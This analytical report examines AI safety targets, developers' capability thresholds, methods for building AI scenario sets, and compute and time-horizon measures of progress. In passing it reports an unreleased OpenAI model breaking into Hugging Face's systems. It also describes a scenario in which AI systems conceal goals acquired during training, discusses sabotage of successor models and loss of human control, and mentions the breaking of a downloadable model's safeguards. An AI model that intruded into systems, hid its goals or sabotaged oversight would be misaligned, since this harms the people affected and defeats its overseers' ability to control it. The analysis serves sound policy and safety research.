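A model that stays below a threshold can still be unsafe, though. In July 2026 another unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, when OpenAI had not designated any model Critical. People also disagree about what the rules require. According to Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has ...* (2026), safety experts claimed in February that OpenAI had skipped required safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model with High cyber risk. OpenAI replied that the safeguards applied only if the model could also work alone for long periods, and that this model had not shown it could. OpenAI has since promised to revise the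 framework. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes one safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before public release.

Compliance with a capability rule cannot be added up across companies, because if eleven developers follow the rule and one doesn't, that one may still cause a catastrophe. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy around this problem in February 2026. It had earlier described the policy as a public promise that it would neither train nor release a model that could cause a catastrophe without measures to keep the risks acceptable. Version 3.0 dropped the implied pledge to pause. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) keeps the new structure, which separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic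 argues that if careful developers stop and others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace of AI development.

Anthropic still commits to delay in two situations. One is when it has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up. The other is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can show that catastrophic risk is contained, and Anthropic's own protections fall short of theirs. It says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases, but it makes no firm commitment to delay when competitors are close behind and careless, which is when the target is hardest to meet. This case corresponds to the "rival states" row of the earlier table, with companies in place of governments.

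Williams and Freund were critical at first but became more positive. Anthropic would have lost considerable public trust by breaking its pledge, and an actual pause might have pushed others to act. But a footnote in the old policy already let the company loosen its safeguards if rivals did not match them, and Williams and Freund had doubted that it would ever pause. They also report Anthropic's argument that the old policy gave it a reason not to admit crossing a threshold, because doing so triggered very burdensome measures. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, concedes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that people could easily have taken the old policy for a binding promise. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the post called the move from an unconditional to a conditional policy "massive". The critics seem to have the stronger case for scenario building, because a model should show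 the company pausing only when its conditions are met.

Measuring capabilities has turned out to be hard. Anthropic's threshold for automated research is met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI probably doubles the pace of progress. Doubling means two years of progress in one, so if a normal year multiplies effective compute by 9, a doubled year multiplies it by 81. In July 2026, Anthropic had to clarify that a large speedup from AI does not count if other factors slow research down enough to keep overall progress steady. It also admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

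OpenAI's leaders now want thresholds that the whole industry shares. According to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman propose that developers show adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. They suggest setting the thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders can't verify OpenAI's figures, and the proposal does not say how the thresholds would be enforced. Still, it addresses the weakness that Anthropic identified, because a company that stops at a shared threshold does not lose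 the lead to one that continues.

### An outcome to avoid

Altman and Brockman write that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than give up humanity's control over its future. A target of avoiding a specific outcome like this is easy to explain. It also doesn't require adding up risks across developers, since one developer's loss of control over a powerful enough system would affect everyone.

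It is hard to say when people have lost control of an AI system. Altman and Brockman argue that this could happen even with a fully aligned system, one that does what its developers intend, if its abilities went far beyond what people can understand. For example, if a finance ministry approved every budget an AI system drafted because nobody there could check the reasoning, officials would still sign the budgets, but it would be debatable whether they were in control.

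A modeller also needs a probability, because no pathway that includes very capable AI can reduce the chance of losing control to zero. The target then becomes "keep the chance of losing control below *T*", with a date, as with the Paris limits. This target is again a ceiling or a budget and has the same measurement problems.

It is better to check a safety target against an event that would come before the harmful outcome, since the outcome itself may be irreversible. Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong case that their AI systems will not carry out sabotage that lastingly raises the odds of a later catastrophe, for instance by manipulating how their successors are trained. Investigators can search logs for such sabotage. OpenAI wants the first shared threshold to focus on monitorability, meaning how reliably people or automated monitors can spot bad behaviour in a model's reasoning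 and actions. People would probably lose the ability to monitor a system before they lost control of it, but how long before is unknown.

### Whether anyone can estimate these probabilities

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, reject the probability estimates that risk ceilings and budgets are based on. They see three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic. The first is to use past cases, as insurers do, but there are no past cases similar to human extinction caused by AI. The second is to use a theory. Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids because they have counted thousands of small impacts and can use physics to extend the trend, but there is no comparable theory of AI development and politics. The third is personal judgement, and people's judgements differ widely. In a 2022 forecasting tournament,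 the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, while the median superforecaster (someone with a record of good predictions) put it at 0.38%.

A forecaster's good track record does not help much either. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, except that one never gives a figure below 1%. Showing that the other is better would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and about a trillion under another. A forecaster who says 1% when the true probability is one in a million could therefore have an excellent record. Narayanan and Kapoor add that governments should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of numbers that nobody can justify, and they prefer policies that help even if the risk is negligible.

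In a comment on AI Snake Oil, the blog where the essay appeared, Aryeh Englander replied that the risk could be high as well as low, so policies should also hold up if it is high. This is hard to dispute, and it weakens the essay's confident claim that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk. A product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus replied in *A case for nuanced risk assessment* that probabilities let the public hold forecasters to account. That works for milestones such as test scores, which Narayanan and Kapoor also think people can forecast, but not for very rare events, where their arithmetic about track records seems right.

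For a scenario framework, the most useful reply to the critics is that many decisions need less precision than they assume. A doctoral researcher, writing on Gary Marcus's blog, suggests starting with the decision thresholds, because a risk estimate matters only if it changes what someone does. For example, both medians from the tournament are below a target of 5% for the period and above a target of 0.1%. The disagreement matters for a target between them, such as 1%.

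Comparing policies can take even less. If all four risks in the earlier table of tests and caps were ten times too high, the better policy in each world would stay the same. But the lowest risk among rival states would be 0.6% instead of 6%, so a 2% target that had looked out of reach there would be easy to meet. The comparison holds only if the error is about the same for every policy, which is doubtful when one of them is an untried treaty.

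Capability thresholds avoid some of the problem, since testers don't need to know the probability of a catastrophe to check whether a model finds software flaws. But choosing a threshold still involves a judgement about risk, even if nobody writes down a probability. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection therefore applies to capability thresholds too, though with less force.

Another commenter on the essay pointed out that AI has no clear equivalent of the policy-free baselines that climate modellers use. AI companies try to make their systems controllable even without a safety policy, because customers want products that follow instructions. It is therefore unclear what "no safety effort" would mean, and a target such as "halve the risk" has no obvious baseline to be measured from.

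### When one target works against another

A path can meet one safety target while missing another. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a government merges all advanced AI work into one closely guarded project. Because the project has no competitors, it can wait for safeguards, and the chance of losing control of an AI system falls from 4% to 1%. But the chance that the people in charge use it to seize lasting power rises from 1% to 5%. If the limit is 2% for each danger, the merged project meets the limit for loss of control but exceeds the limit for seizure of power. Leaving the companies to compete has the opposite result.

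The companies' arguments reflect both sides of this trade-off. Altman and Brockman write that competition helps prevent power from concentrating in one organisation, while Anthropic warns that it lets the least careful developer set the pace. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, the American national project leads to US dominance, which other countries might well regard as itself a catastrophe.

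Some measures reduce both dangers. For the most capable systems, Anthropic recommends controls that stop any insider, including the chief executive, from misusing them. Strict logs and divided access make it harder for an AI system to sabotage its successors and for a small group of people to turn it against everyone else. A merged project with such controls, answerable to outsiders, might meet both limits, though it is unclear who could enforce those limits against a government.

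Limits on yearly risk and total risk can also conflict. A path whose risk starts at 1% a year and halves every eight months exceeds a yearly limit of 0.1% for more than two years, but its total risk never exceeds 1%. A path that stays at 0.05% a year is always within the yearly limit, but its total risk reaches almost 5% over a century. Someone who cares mainly about the next election could therefore call the second path safe, while someone who cares mainly about the next century could call the first one safe.

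Koessler and colleagues note that a common unit, such as expected deaths, lets people compare different risks. But there is no agreed way to convert a lasting dictatorship into deaths, so a single combined score would hide a moral judgement. It seems better to set a separate limit for each danger and report which limits a pathway exceeds. More pathways will fail under separate limits, but a reader can see whether one failed because people lost control of the AI or because a few people gained control of everyone else.

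## How sets of AI scenarios are built and what they vary

A government that has picked a safety target still needs a set of scenarios to test it in. Scenario authors mostly use one of three methods: they cross two drivers, list every combination of many drivers, or score how the drivers affect each other. Three of the six drivers in the Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), which the UK government uses for planning, can illustrate each method. Capability can improve fast or slowly. Security, which covers both whether AI systems stay under human control and how well people prevent misuse, can be strong or weak. States can cooperate or be rivals.

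### Two axes and four worlds

The simplest method, which Wack's planners tried at Shell's French company, is to pick two drivers, cross them, and write a story for each of the four combinations. Crossing capability with cooperation gives scenarios in which progress is either fast or slow and states are either cooperating or rivals.

This leaves the author to decide how strong security is in each scenario. The author might plausibly assume that rivals who race ahead neglect it, but the grid doesn't show this assumption. A reader looking for a scenario with fast progress, rivalry and strong security won't find one, and can't tell whether the author thought it impossible or never considered it.

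Two axes are more useful for explaining a set of scenarios than for building one. The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* introduces five scenarios by whether AI progress is fast or gradual, and whether one dominant actor or several competing ones develop the most advanced systems. These axes give only four combinations, so at least two of the five scenarios must share one. Those scenarios must differ on other drivers, which the think tank identified using a much larger table.

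### Every combination, minus the impossible ones

In morphological analysis, researchers list the drivers and the possible states of each, then write out every combination in a table. Three drivers with two states each give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 worlds. The researchers then remove any world that contains two states that can't occur together. For example, if they decide that rivalry rules out strong security, they remove the two worlds with that pair, one with fast progress and one with slow, which leaves six.

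Comparing drivers two at a time saves a lot of effort when there are many of them. The Centre for Future Generations began with 25 candidate drivers and dropped those that mattered mainly through another driver. It dropped public backlash because backlash mostly affects the chance of a treaty, and job losses because they mostly follow from what AI can do. The nine remaining drivers, each either true or false, make 512 combinations. Ruling out one pair of values for two drivers removes 128 of them.

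The first version of the UK scenarios, from 2023, used a smaller table and involved more people, with over 70 experts taking part. Five uncertainties with two extremes each gave 32 combinations, and checking each outcome against every other cut these to 13. The experts then voted for the five they considered most diverse and informative.

Whether two conditions are incompatible can depend on exactly how they are defined. The Centre for Future Generations ruled out combining a "clear front-runner", a developer at least a year ahead of all its competitors, with a "narrow US lead" unless there is an international agreement. The think tank's table defines a narrow US lead as less than a year over China, which conflicts with an American front-runner. But the accompanying text describes it as a lead of at least a year, so an American front-runner would satisfy both conditions. The think tank probably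 meant the table's definition, but a reader who used the text's would keep scenarios that the think tank excluded.

The think tank also removed combinations that it considered possible but less relevant to policymakers. It left out futures in which anyone can download powerful AI models and nobody misuses them on a large scale, though it said it did not consider these futures unlikely. Leaving them out is reasonable when the aim is to learn how a policy might fail, but it is a serious loss when testing a safety target, because the target might be met in those futures and it would be useful to know why.

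### Scoring how drivers affect each other

Few pairs of driver states are impossible. Rivalry makes strong security harder, but rivals might still secure their systems, at least against each other. Cross-impact balance allows for this by scoring how strongly each state of one driver promotes or hinders each state of another. It keeps the combinations in which every driver is in the state that the others, on balance, promote most.

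The Government Office for Science describes how its drivers tend to go together and why. For example, safety measures lag behind fast progress, and high capability encourages arms races. The signs of the values in the table follow this reasoning, but their sizes are invented. A zero means there is no clear effect in either direction.

| If the world has | Push towards fast progress | Push towards strong security | Push towards cooperation |
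|---|---|---|---|
| Fast progress | – | −2 | −1 |
| Slow progress | – | +1 | 0 |
| Strong security | 0 | – | 0 |
| Weak security | 0 | – | 0 |
| Cooperation | 0 | +3 | – |
| Rivalry | +1 | −2 | – |

An analyst checks whether a world is consistent by adding up the effects on each driver from the other two. Depending on the driver, a positive total means that progress should be fast, security strong, or states cooperative. A negative total means the opposite, and zero allows either. For example, in a world with fast progress, strong security and cooperation, security gets −2 from fast progress and +3 from cooperation, so it should be strong, and it is. But cooperation gets −1 from fast progress and nothing from security, so the states should be rivals. Since they cooperate in this world, it is inconsistent.

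| World | Total for fast progress | Total for strong security | Total for cooperation | Consistent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast, strong, cooperation | 0 | +1 | −1 | No |
| Fast, strong, rivalry | +1 | −4 | −1 | No |
| Fast, weak, cooperation | 0 | +1 | −1 | No |
| Fast, weak, rivalry | +1 | −4 | −1 | Yes |
| Slow, strong, cooperation | 0 | +4 | 0 | Yes |
| Slow, strong, rivalry | +1 | −1 | 0 | No |
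| Slow, weak, cooperation | 0 | +4 | 0 | No |
| Slow, weak, rivalry | +1 | −1 | 0 | No |

The only two consistent worlds are a dangerous race and slow, secure progress among states that cooperate. The fast and secure world that most AI developers say they want is inconsistent only because its total for cooperation is −1. If strong security also helped states to cooperate, with a score of +2, perhaps because they could then check each other's AI systems, that total would rise to +1 and the world would become consistent. Anyone who believes in fast and safe development can therefore see which score they have to argue for.

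The Government Office for Science notes that low security could also prompt cooperation, since accidents frighten governments. If the scores are changed so that weak security counts +2 for cooperation and strong security goes back to zero, no world with fast progress is consistent. Rivals race until something goes wrong, then cooperate. Cooperation makes AI secure, the fear fades, the race starts again, and security weakens. History could easily follow a cycle like this, but a method that looks for stable combinations excludes every stage of it. A story can include the cycle. In the Centre for Future Generations' Diplomacy scenario, a major AI incident slows the growth of the largest training runs, and in one of its endings, Unstable Pause, competition starts the scaling again.

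The check can also show that a driver combines different things. Open Frontier, one of the UK scenarios, has slow progress, weak security and little cooperation. The table excludes this combination because rivalry is assumed to speed AI up. In Open Frontier, rivalry slows AI down because geopolitical conflict disrupts supply chains and leaves developers short of computing power. Both effects seem plausible, so "rivalry" should probably be split into separate drivers for competition that draws money into AI and conflict that cuts off the supply of chips.

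Real applications need far more scores. A full matrix for the UK's six drivers, each on a five-point scale, would have 750, many of them guesses. None of the main published sets appears to have used cross-impact scores.

### Four courses for capability

The simplest published set varies only how capable AI becomes. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), describes four scenarios. It rates AI in each scenario on nine abilities, such as language, creativity and physical manipulation, using a scale where 5 is roughly human level. The best systems of late 2024 scored 2 or 3 on all nine. If progress stalls, these scores hardly change by 2030. If it accelerates, AI reaches 5 on the seven abilities that don't involve robots and 4 on the other two.

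They also extrapolated the time horizon, here the length of software task that AI completes at least half the time.

| Course | What happens to the time horizon | Software tasks by mid-2030 | Historical comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stalls | Doubles once, then stops | 4 hours | Airliner speeds after 1960 |
| Slows | Each doubling takes 30% longer | 2 days | Discovery of antibiotics after the 1960s |
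| Continues | Doubles at the current rate | 24 days | Computing power of chips |
| Accelerates | Each doubling comes 10% faster | More than a month | Cost of reading DNA |

The paper uses information up to October 2025, and its lowest figure went out of date quickly. According to the Government Office for Science, the best systems could already complete tasks of about 12 hours in February 2026, the month the paper appeared. If a "day" means eight working hours, that is three quarters of the 2030 figure in the slowing course. As Hobbs and colleagues allow, progress could still stall later and at a higher level than in the paper's stalled world.

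The scenarios have no assigned probabilities. The experts consulted mostly expected something between slowing and continuing progress, but thought a wide range of outcomes was plausible. Each course of progress also has two variants in which some abilities are more or less advanced than the rest. In "Forgetful AI", for instance, progress is fast overall, but systems still struggle to learn anything lasting after their training. Such differences between abilities might matter for safety as much as the overall level does, since a system that can't build on experience could be easier to keep within known limits.

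The causes of each course are less clearly separated. A stall might come from technical limits, a collapse in investment, public caution, or policy that stops development, deliberately or not. The cause matters for a safety target because a stall caused by policy would show that governments can stop AI development, while a technical limit wouldn't show whether they could. The OECD's stalled course combines stalls caused by policy with stalls that have other causes. The SSPs avoid this problem by leaving climate policy out of their narratives.

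### Five scenarios, revised

The Government Office for Science handles policy more carefully, leaving any intervention by the UK government out of its scenarios so that British officials can add their own. The scenarios do include other countries' decisions, mostly through the driver for global cooperation. This split suits British officials, who can't choose what the US and China do, but it would not work for the US and China planning together.

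The drivers of the scenarios are capability, security, cooperation, access to AI models, adoption, and labour displacement. The five scenarios fall into three groups. In Slow Burn and Open Frontier, progress slows, and the two differ mainly in whether powerful models stay with a few companies or spread widely. In Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy, progress continues. People stay involved in most tasks in Augmented Growth, while in Transformation Economy AI displaces them and the profits go largely overseas. In Take-Off, AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, the US and China race each other, and AI systems conceal goals they picked up by accident during training.

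The earlier edition, the Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios Report*, came out in April 2025, about two years after work on it began. For the June 2026 update, the Office kept the method but separated labour displacement from adoption, because how widely people use AI is distinct from how it affects their jobs. It also moved limits on inputs such as computing power and data into the capability driver, and renamed "safety" as "security". The Office added the Augmented Growth scenario partly to balance risks with opportunities. Augmented Growth replaced Unpredictable Advanced AI, whose themes moved into the Take-Off scenario.

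Some scores changed a great deal between the two editions. AI on a Knife Edge had a 4 out of 5 for safety, but its successor, Take-Off, has a 1. The capability score of the scenario now called Open Frontier fell from 3 to 1. The Office sets the capability scale relative to current systems, so a lower score doesn't necessarily mean weaker AI, and even a 1 stands for AI substantially more capable than that of 2026. This makes scores from the two editions hard to compare. The update is also inconsistent about Slow Burn's access score, which is 2 in the list of changes but 3 in the scenario itself.

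### Stories first, numbers afterwards

The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, varies governance most directly. Its drivers include a binding safety treaty and, separately, an escalating rivalry between the US and China. Its five scenarios are Plateau, Big AI, Diplomacy, Arms Race and Take-off, each with two endings. Arms Race originally led to acute conflict, but outside experts argued that the powers might instead settle into a long, tense standoff, so the think tank wrote both endings.

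It names the SSPs, Shell's energy scenarios and a RAND study of emerging technology among its models. The idea of placing AI within wider patterns of inequality, environmental pressure and governments' ability to act comes from the SSPs. It also gives numbers for the computing power of the largest training run each year. Growth starts at 2.5 times a year in Plateau and 3.5 times in Take-off, then slows in every scenario, though less in Take-off.

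These numbers play a different role from those in climate research. Riahi and colleagues fed population and income into models that could fail to find a solution, as happened in SSP3. The think tank chose its growth rates to match stories it had already written. The rates make the stories more precise, and a reader can object that 3.5 is too high, but they can't show that a story is impossible. The think tank considers the comparison between scenarios more useful than any single figure.

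### Stress tests and safety targets

The table compares the three sets on the points that matter most for a safety target.

| | OECD paper (Hobbs and colleagues) | UK (Government Office for Science) | Centre for Future Generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of worlds | 4, plus 8 variants | 5 | 5, with 2 endings each |
| Is capability a driver? | Yes, the main one | Yes, one of six | Yes, through useful AI agents and automated AI research |
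| Is compute given in numbers for each world? | No | No, only in words | Yes |
| Is governance an input or a result? | A possible cause of each course | An input, without UK policy | Mostly an input, though events in the stories also shape it |
| Where does safety come in? | Not rated | An input, scored from 1 to 5 | An input, through alignment and safeguards against misuse |
| Is there a safety target? | No | No | No |

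The closest thing to a safety target is the think tank's definition of working safeguards, which must prevent misuse that causes more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in economic damage, or a shift of more than 3% in election results. This limit on harm is quite usable, but the authors decide at the start whether a world has such safeguards, so they use the limit to describe the world rather than to test it.

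All three sets aim to help governments prepare, and two explicitly recommend stress-testing, in which officials ask how an existing policy would do in each world. In the first section's table, that means reading down one policy's column, whereas finding a policy that meets a target means searching along one world's row. Both tasks require the same cells, which the published sets leave the user to fill in. The Government Office for Science also recommends backcasting, but leaves officials to choose the future they want and work out the steps towards it.

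The larger obstacle is that the UK scenarios already specify how secure AI is. Take-Off has weak security because its authors rated its security 1. A policy that made AI secure in Take-Off would therefore turn it into a different scenario. The SSP stories leave out radiative forcing, the quantity that the limit applies to, and models calculate it afterwards. A set of AI scenarios could do the same by including only the conditions that make security easier or harder, such as whether anyone knows how to align very capable systems, and treating accidents and misuse as results.

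In 2024, the research group Convergence Analysis proposed a more ambitious plan, called AI Clarity, to explore many AI scenarios and then test strategies across them. This would have filled in more of the table than any published set does, though it was closer to stress-testing than to asking which worlds allow a fixed limit. The group also founded an informal network of AI scenario writers, including the Centre for Future Generations, who criticised each other's work.

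### Few worlds, chosen by a few people

Listing every combination is meant to stop authors from considering only the futures they happen to think of, but the final sets are still tiny. The Centre for Future Generations went from 512 combinations to five scenarios. It capped the number of storylines at ten for its readers' sake, so the cap doesn't reflect how many different futures there are. The OECD's variants help a little and take little work, since each changes a few abilities and needs only a paragraph. Cross-impact balance makes the number of scenarios less arbitrary because it keeps every consistent combination, although with many drivers that can still be too many for anyone to read about.

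Authors also don't drop worlds at random. The think tank removed worlds with open models and no large-scale misuse. The Government Office for Science generally assumes that more capable AI leads to wider adoption, though it accepts that restricted access, law or culture could keep adoption low. A world with very capable AI that few people are allowed to use, under close supervision, is less dramatic than Take-Off, but it is among the more promising places to look for a reachable safety target. Stress-testers have good reasons to prefer troubled worlds, so a set made for them will probably contain too few calm ones for finding such a target.

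Authors' taste affects every method, from the choice of drivers to the last vote. The two-axis method does nothing to limit this. With a morphological table, authors at least have to give a reason for each combination they rule out, and with cross-impact scores, a critic can change one judgement and rerun the check. The published sets relied mainly on outside experts, which helps only if the experts differ. The Centre for Future Generations excluded people directly affiliated with industry from its group of 20. But the field is small, and Hobbs, who drafted the OECD paper, also contributed to the Centre's scenarios and the UK's. The UK's three capability courses also closely resemble three of the OECD's four. Agreement between these sets is therefore much weaker evidence than agreement between independent teams would be.

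A vivid story can also seem far more likely than it is, because each added event makes it easier to picture while lowering its probability. A story that depends on five independent events, each with an 80% chance, has only a 33% chance of happening. In one ending of Plateau, a research collective breaks the safeguards of a downloadable AI model by December 2027, and the specific date makes this seem like a known fact. The think tank's paired endings are a fairly good remedy. In the other ending, a single large training run disappoints, and the same beginning leads to a mild slump in which AI stays useful. Hobbs and colleagues instead list evidence for and against each course.

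None of the three sets gives likelihoods, so people who use them to plan supply their own. The UK's health department adapted the official scenarios by treating high AI capability as a baseline assumption. It kept Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off, and left out the two scenarios in which progress slows. That may be sensible given how fast AI has improved, but it removed Open Frontier, the only scenario in the set where open models let malicious use spread even though AI progress has slowed.

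## Compute growth and capability gains as model inputs

If AI scenarios stop fixing the level of security in advance, they have to calculate it from something else. In climate research, the calculation starts with population and income. Population works well because it has a standard unit and a long census record, demographers can defend a range for 2100, and more people tend to cause more emissions. A driver of AI progress likewise needs a unit, a history, a plausible range, and a link to the harm that the target limits.

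| Driver | Unit | History | Plausible range | Link to harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Arithmetic operations | Long and fairly good | Narrow for a few years, since data centres take time to build | Indirect |
| Algorithmic efficiency | Compute saved for the same result | Inferred from past AI models | Wide | Indirect |
| Time horizon | Human working time | Since 2019, mostly from one organisation | Wide, and unclear for the best systems | Indirect, and mainly about software |
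| AI's share of AI research | Several, none standard | About a year, mostly company data | Very wide | Indirect, through the pace of progress |

Compute does best, mainly because it is a physical quantity. Nobody has measured how any of the four affects the probability of a catastrophe.

### Compute and algorithms

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. Anyone who knows how many chips the developers used, and for how long, can estimate it. *GATE* (2025), a model of AI and the economy from the research group Epoch AI, uses Nvidia's H100 chip as its benchmark. The chip costs about $30,000 and performs about 10^15 operations a second, which works out to roughly 10^18 operations a year for each dollar spent on chips. Chips worth $10 million, running at full speed for a year, would therefore reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations. The $10 million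 doesn't include buildings, networks, electricity or staff.

Algorithmic efficiency is harder to measure. Researchers estimate it by comparing how much compute older and newer AI models need to reach the same score. The studies that Epoch AI cites found that the compute needed halves every 9 to 16 months, so algorithms improve by a factor of 1.7 to 2.5 a year. The latest of these studies dates from 2024, before the first reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. Higher rates are therefore worth testing too.

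*Effective compute* is physical compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. Suppose training compute grows 5x a year, roughly the pace of the largest language models since 2020. With algorithmic gains of 3x a year, effective compute grows 15x a year and is 15^3 = 3,375 times larger after three years. With algorithmic gains of 6x a year, it grows 30x a year and is 30^3 = 27,000 times larger after three years.

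| Algorithmic gain per year | After three years, with compute growing 5x a year | After three years, with compute frozen |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7x | About 600x | About 5x |
| 2.5x | About 2,000x | About 16x |
| 3x | 3,375x | 27x |
| 6x | 27,000x | 216x |

At a growth rate of 15x a year, developers would close the eightfold gap between the last two rows in about nine months. Uncertainty about algorithms matters more if governments cap compute. If a treaty froze training compute, effective compute would still grow 27-fold in three years at the lower of the two rates of algorithmic progress and 216-fold at the higher one. The second figure exceeds the 125-fold increase that compute growth of 5x a year would produce alone. A cap would probably also slow algorithmic progress, because researchers need chips to test their ideas.

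The assumption about compute can also be wrong. If compute grew steadily at the Centre for Future Generations' starting rates of 2.5x to 3.5x a year and algorithmic gains added 3x a year, effective compute would be about 420 to 1,160 times larger after three years, well below 3,375.

### Time horizons

Effective compute measures what goes into an AI system, but a safety target depends on what the system can do. The best-known measure of capability is the time horizon, developed by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR times people on a set of software tasks, then has AI models attempt the same tasks. For each model, it fits a curve relating the success rate to how long the tasks take people. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

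Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, traces METR's time horizon from about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 to 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. In the first version of METR's chart, the horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. For its January 2026 update, METR (2026) used more long tasks and estimated a doubling time of about 196 days over the whole series, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024.

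Which figure to use depends on why progress sped up. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares how well different curves predict data they were not fitted to. Three of four capability measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch AI attributes to reasoning models. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about the January update, argues that the fast pace will probably not last, because developers have been rapidly expanding reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and the boost will fade once this takes up a sizable share of their compute. A modeller who chooses 89 days therefore assumes that the boost continues or that something else replaces it.

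The choice of doubling time makes a difference of about a year even over a few doublings. In May 2026, METR put the time horizon of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. Going from 16 hours to a working month of 167 hours is a 10.4-fold increase, or about 3.4 doublings (log₂ 10.4).

| Doubling time | Period METR measured | Time from 16 to 167 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | Since 2024 | About 300 days |
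| 131 days | Since 2023 | About 440 days |
| 196 days | Since 2019 | About 665 days |

The starting point is also uncertain. METR's 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. At the middle doubling time, a system that started at 5.3 hours would need about 650 days to reach a working month, and one that started at 66 hours would need about 175 days.

### When the tasks run out

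The intervals are so wide because METR can only place an AI model between the tasks the model completes and those it fails, and the best models now complete nearly all of METR's tasks. In the January update, METR had 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, but it had measured human times for only five and estimated the rest. METR's tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, carried a warning in May that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks METR had then.

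In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. Opus 4.6 came out a few weeks later with an estimate of about 12 hours, and in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) concluded that her forecasts for software engineering were much too conservative. She also warned against taking the 12-hour estimate literally, because the benchmark was nearly saturated. Compute measurements have no such ceiling, since the compute used in a training run a hundred times larger is just as easy to count.

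In November 2026, METR released a new version of its time horizon chart that includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) say that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), AI models remain weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding. METR asked the models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff found none of the results useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results matter for any forecast that extends the software trend to all of AI research, because choosing what to study is a large part of research and can't be checked automatically.

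Some forecasters avoid the ceiling by estimating horizons from a broader index of test scores. Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* describes one such rule of thumb, in which five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index correspond to one doubling of the horizon at 80% success. Using a similar method, Benjamin Todd of the careers charity 80,000 Hours estimated that the best available models can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. The estimate may be right, but it relies on a relationship between the index and the horizon that nobody has been able to check at that length. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #197* reports that OpenAI has published another possible measure, the perplexity of its base models over time. Perplexity isn't limited by the supply of test tasks, but it is even further removed from what a system can do in the world.

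The time horizon is also an uneven unit of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 AI models on 228 tasks without assuming that multiplying human time by a given factor always adds the same amount of difficulty for AI. Difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are a factor of ten. This is a reason to distrust trends fitted across the whole history. Outside that range the relationship is close to what METR assumed, so extrapolating from 30 minutes upwards seems safer, at least as far as task difficulty is concerned.

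### Benchmark hours and office hours

In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that METR's benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI could replace knowledge workers. A computer scores every task, no task involves working with others, and few penalize mistakes. METR itself had already listed most of these differences from real work. Witkin also considers METR's sample of human testers too small and biased. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus adds in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that a 50% success rate is a low standard and that time horizons at 80% success are much shorter.

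Google and OpenAI have published data on how their agents do at real work. Naam calculates from this data that the agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure for unclear instructions and faulty tools. Estimates based on benchmarks are 41 and 33 times higher, respectively. METR had expected some gap, because an expert in a particular codebase can be up to ten times faster than the general programmers who timed its tasks, but Naam's gaps are several times larger than this tenfold difference.

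OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) also reports that, between March and October 2026, success rates rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that take four to eight hours. These rates would put the 50% horizon inside OpenAI at a little over two hours, so a horizon of one working month would be about six doublings away instead of 3.4.

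Naam also concludes that the horizon inside OpenAI is growing far more slowly than forecasters assumed, but results on longer tasks suggest faster growth. In October, agents did better on tasks of four to eight hours than they had in March on tasks half as long, so the horizon at that level of success more than doubled in seven months. Extending the success rates in a straight line gives roughly two doublings, close to METR's trend. Naam looked at 80% success between June and October, and AI's ability to complete long tasks some of the time may well be improving faster than its ability to complete short tasks reliably.

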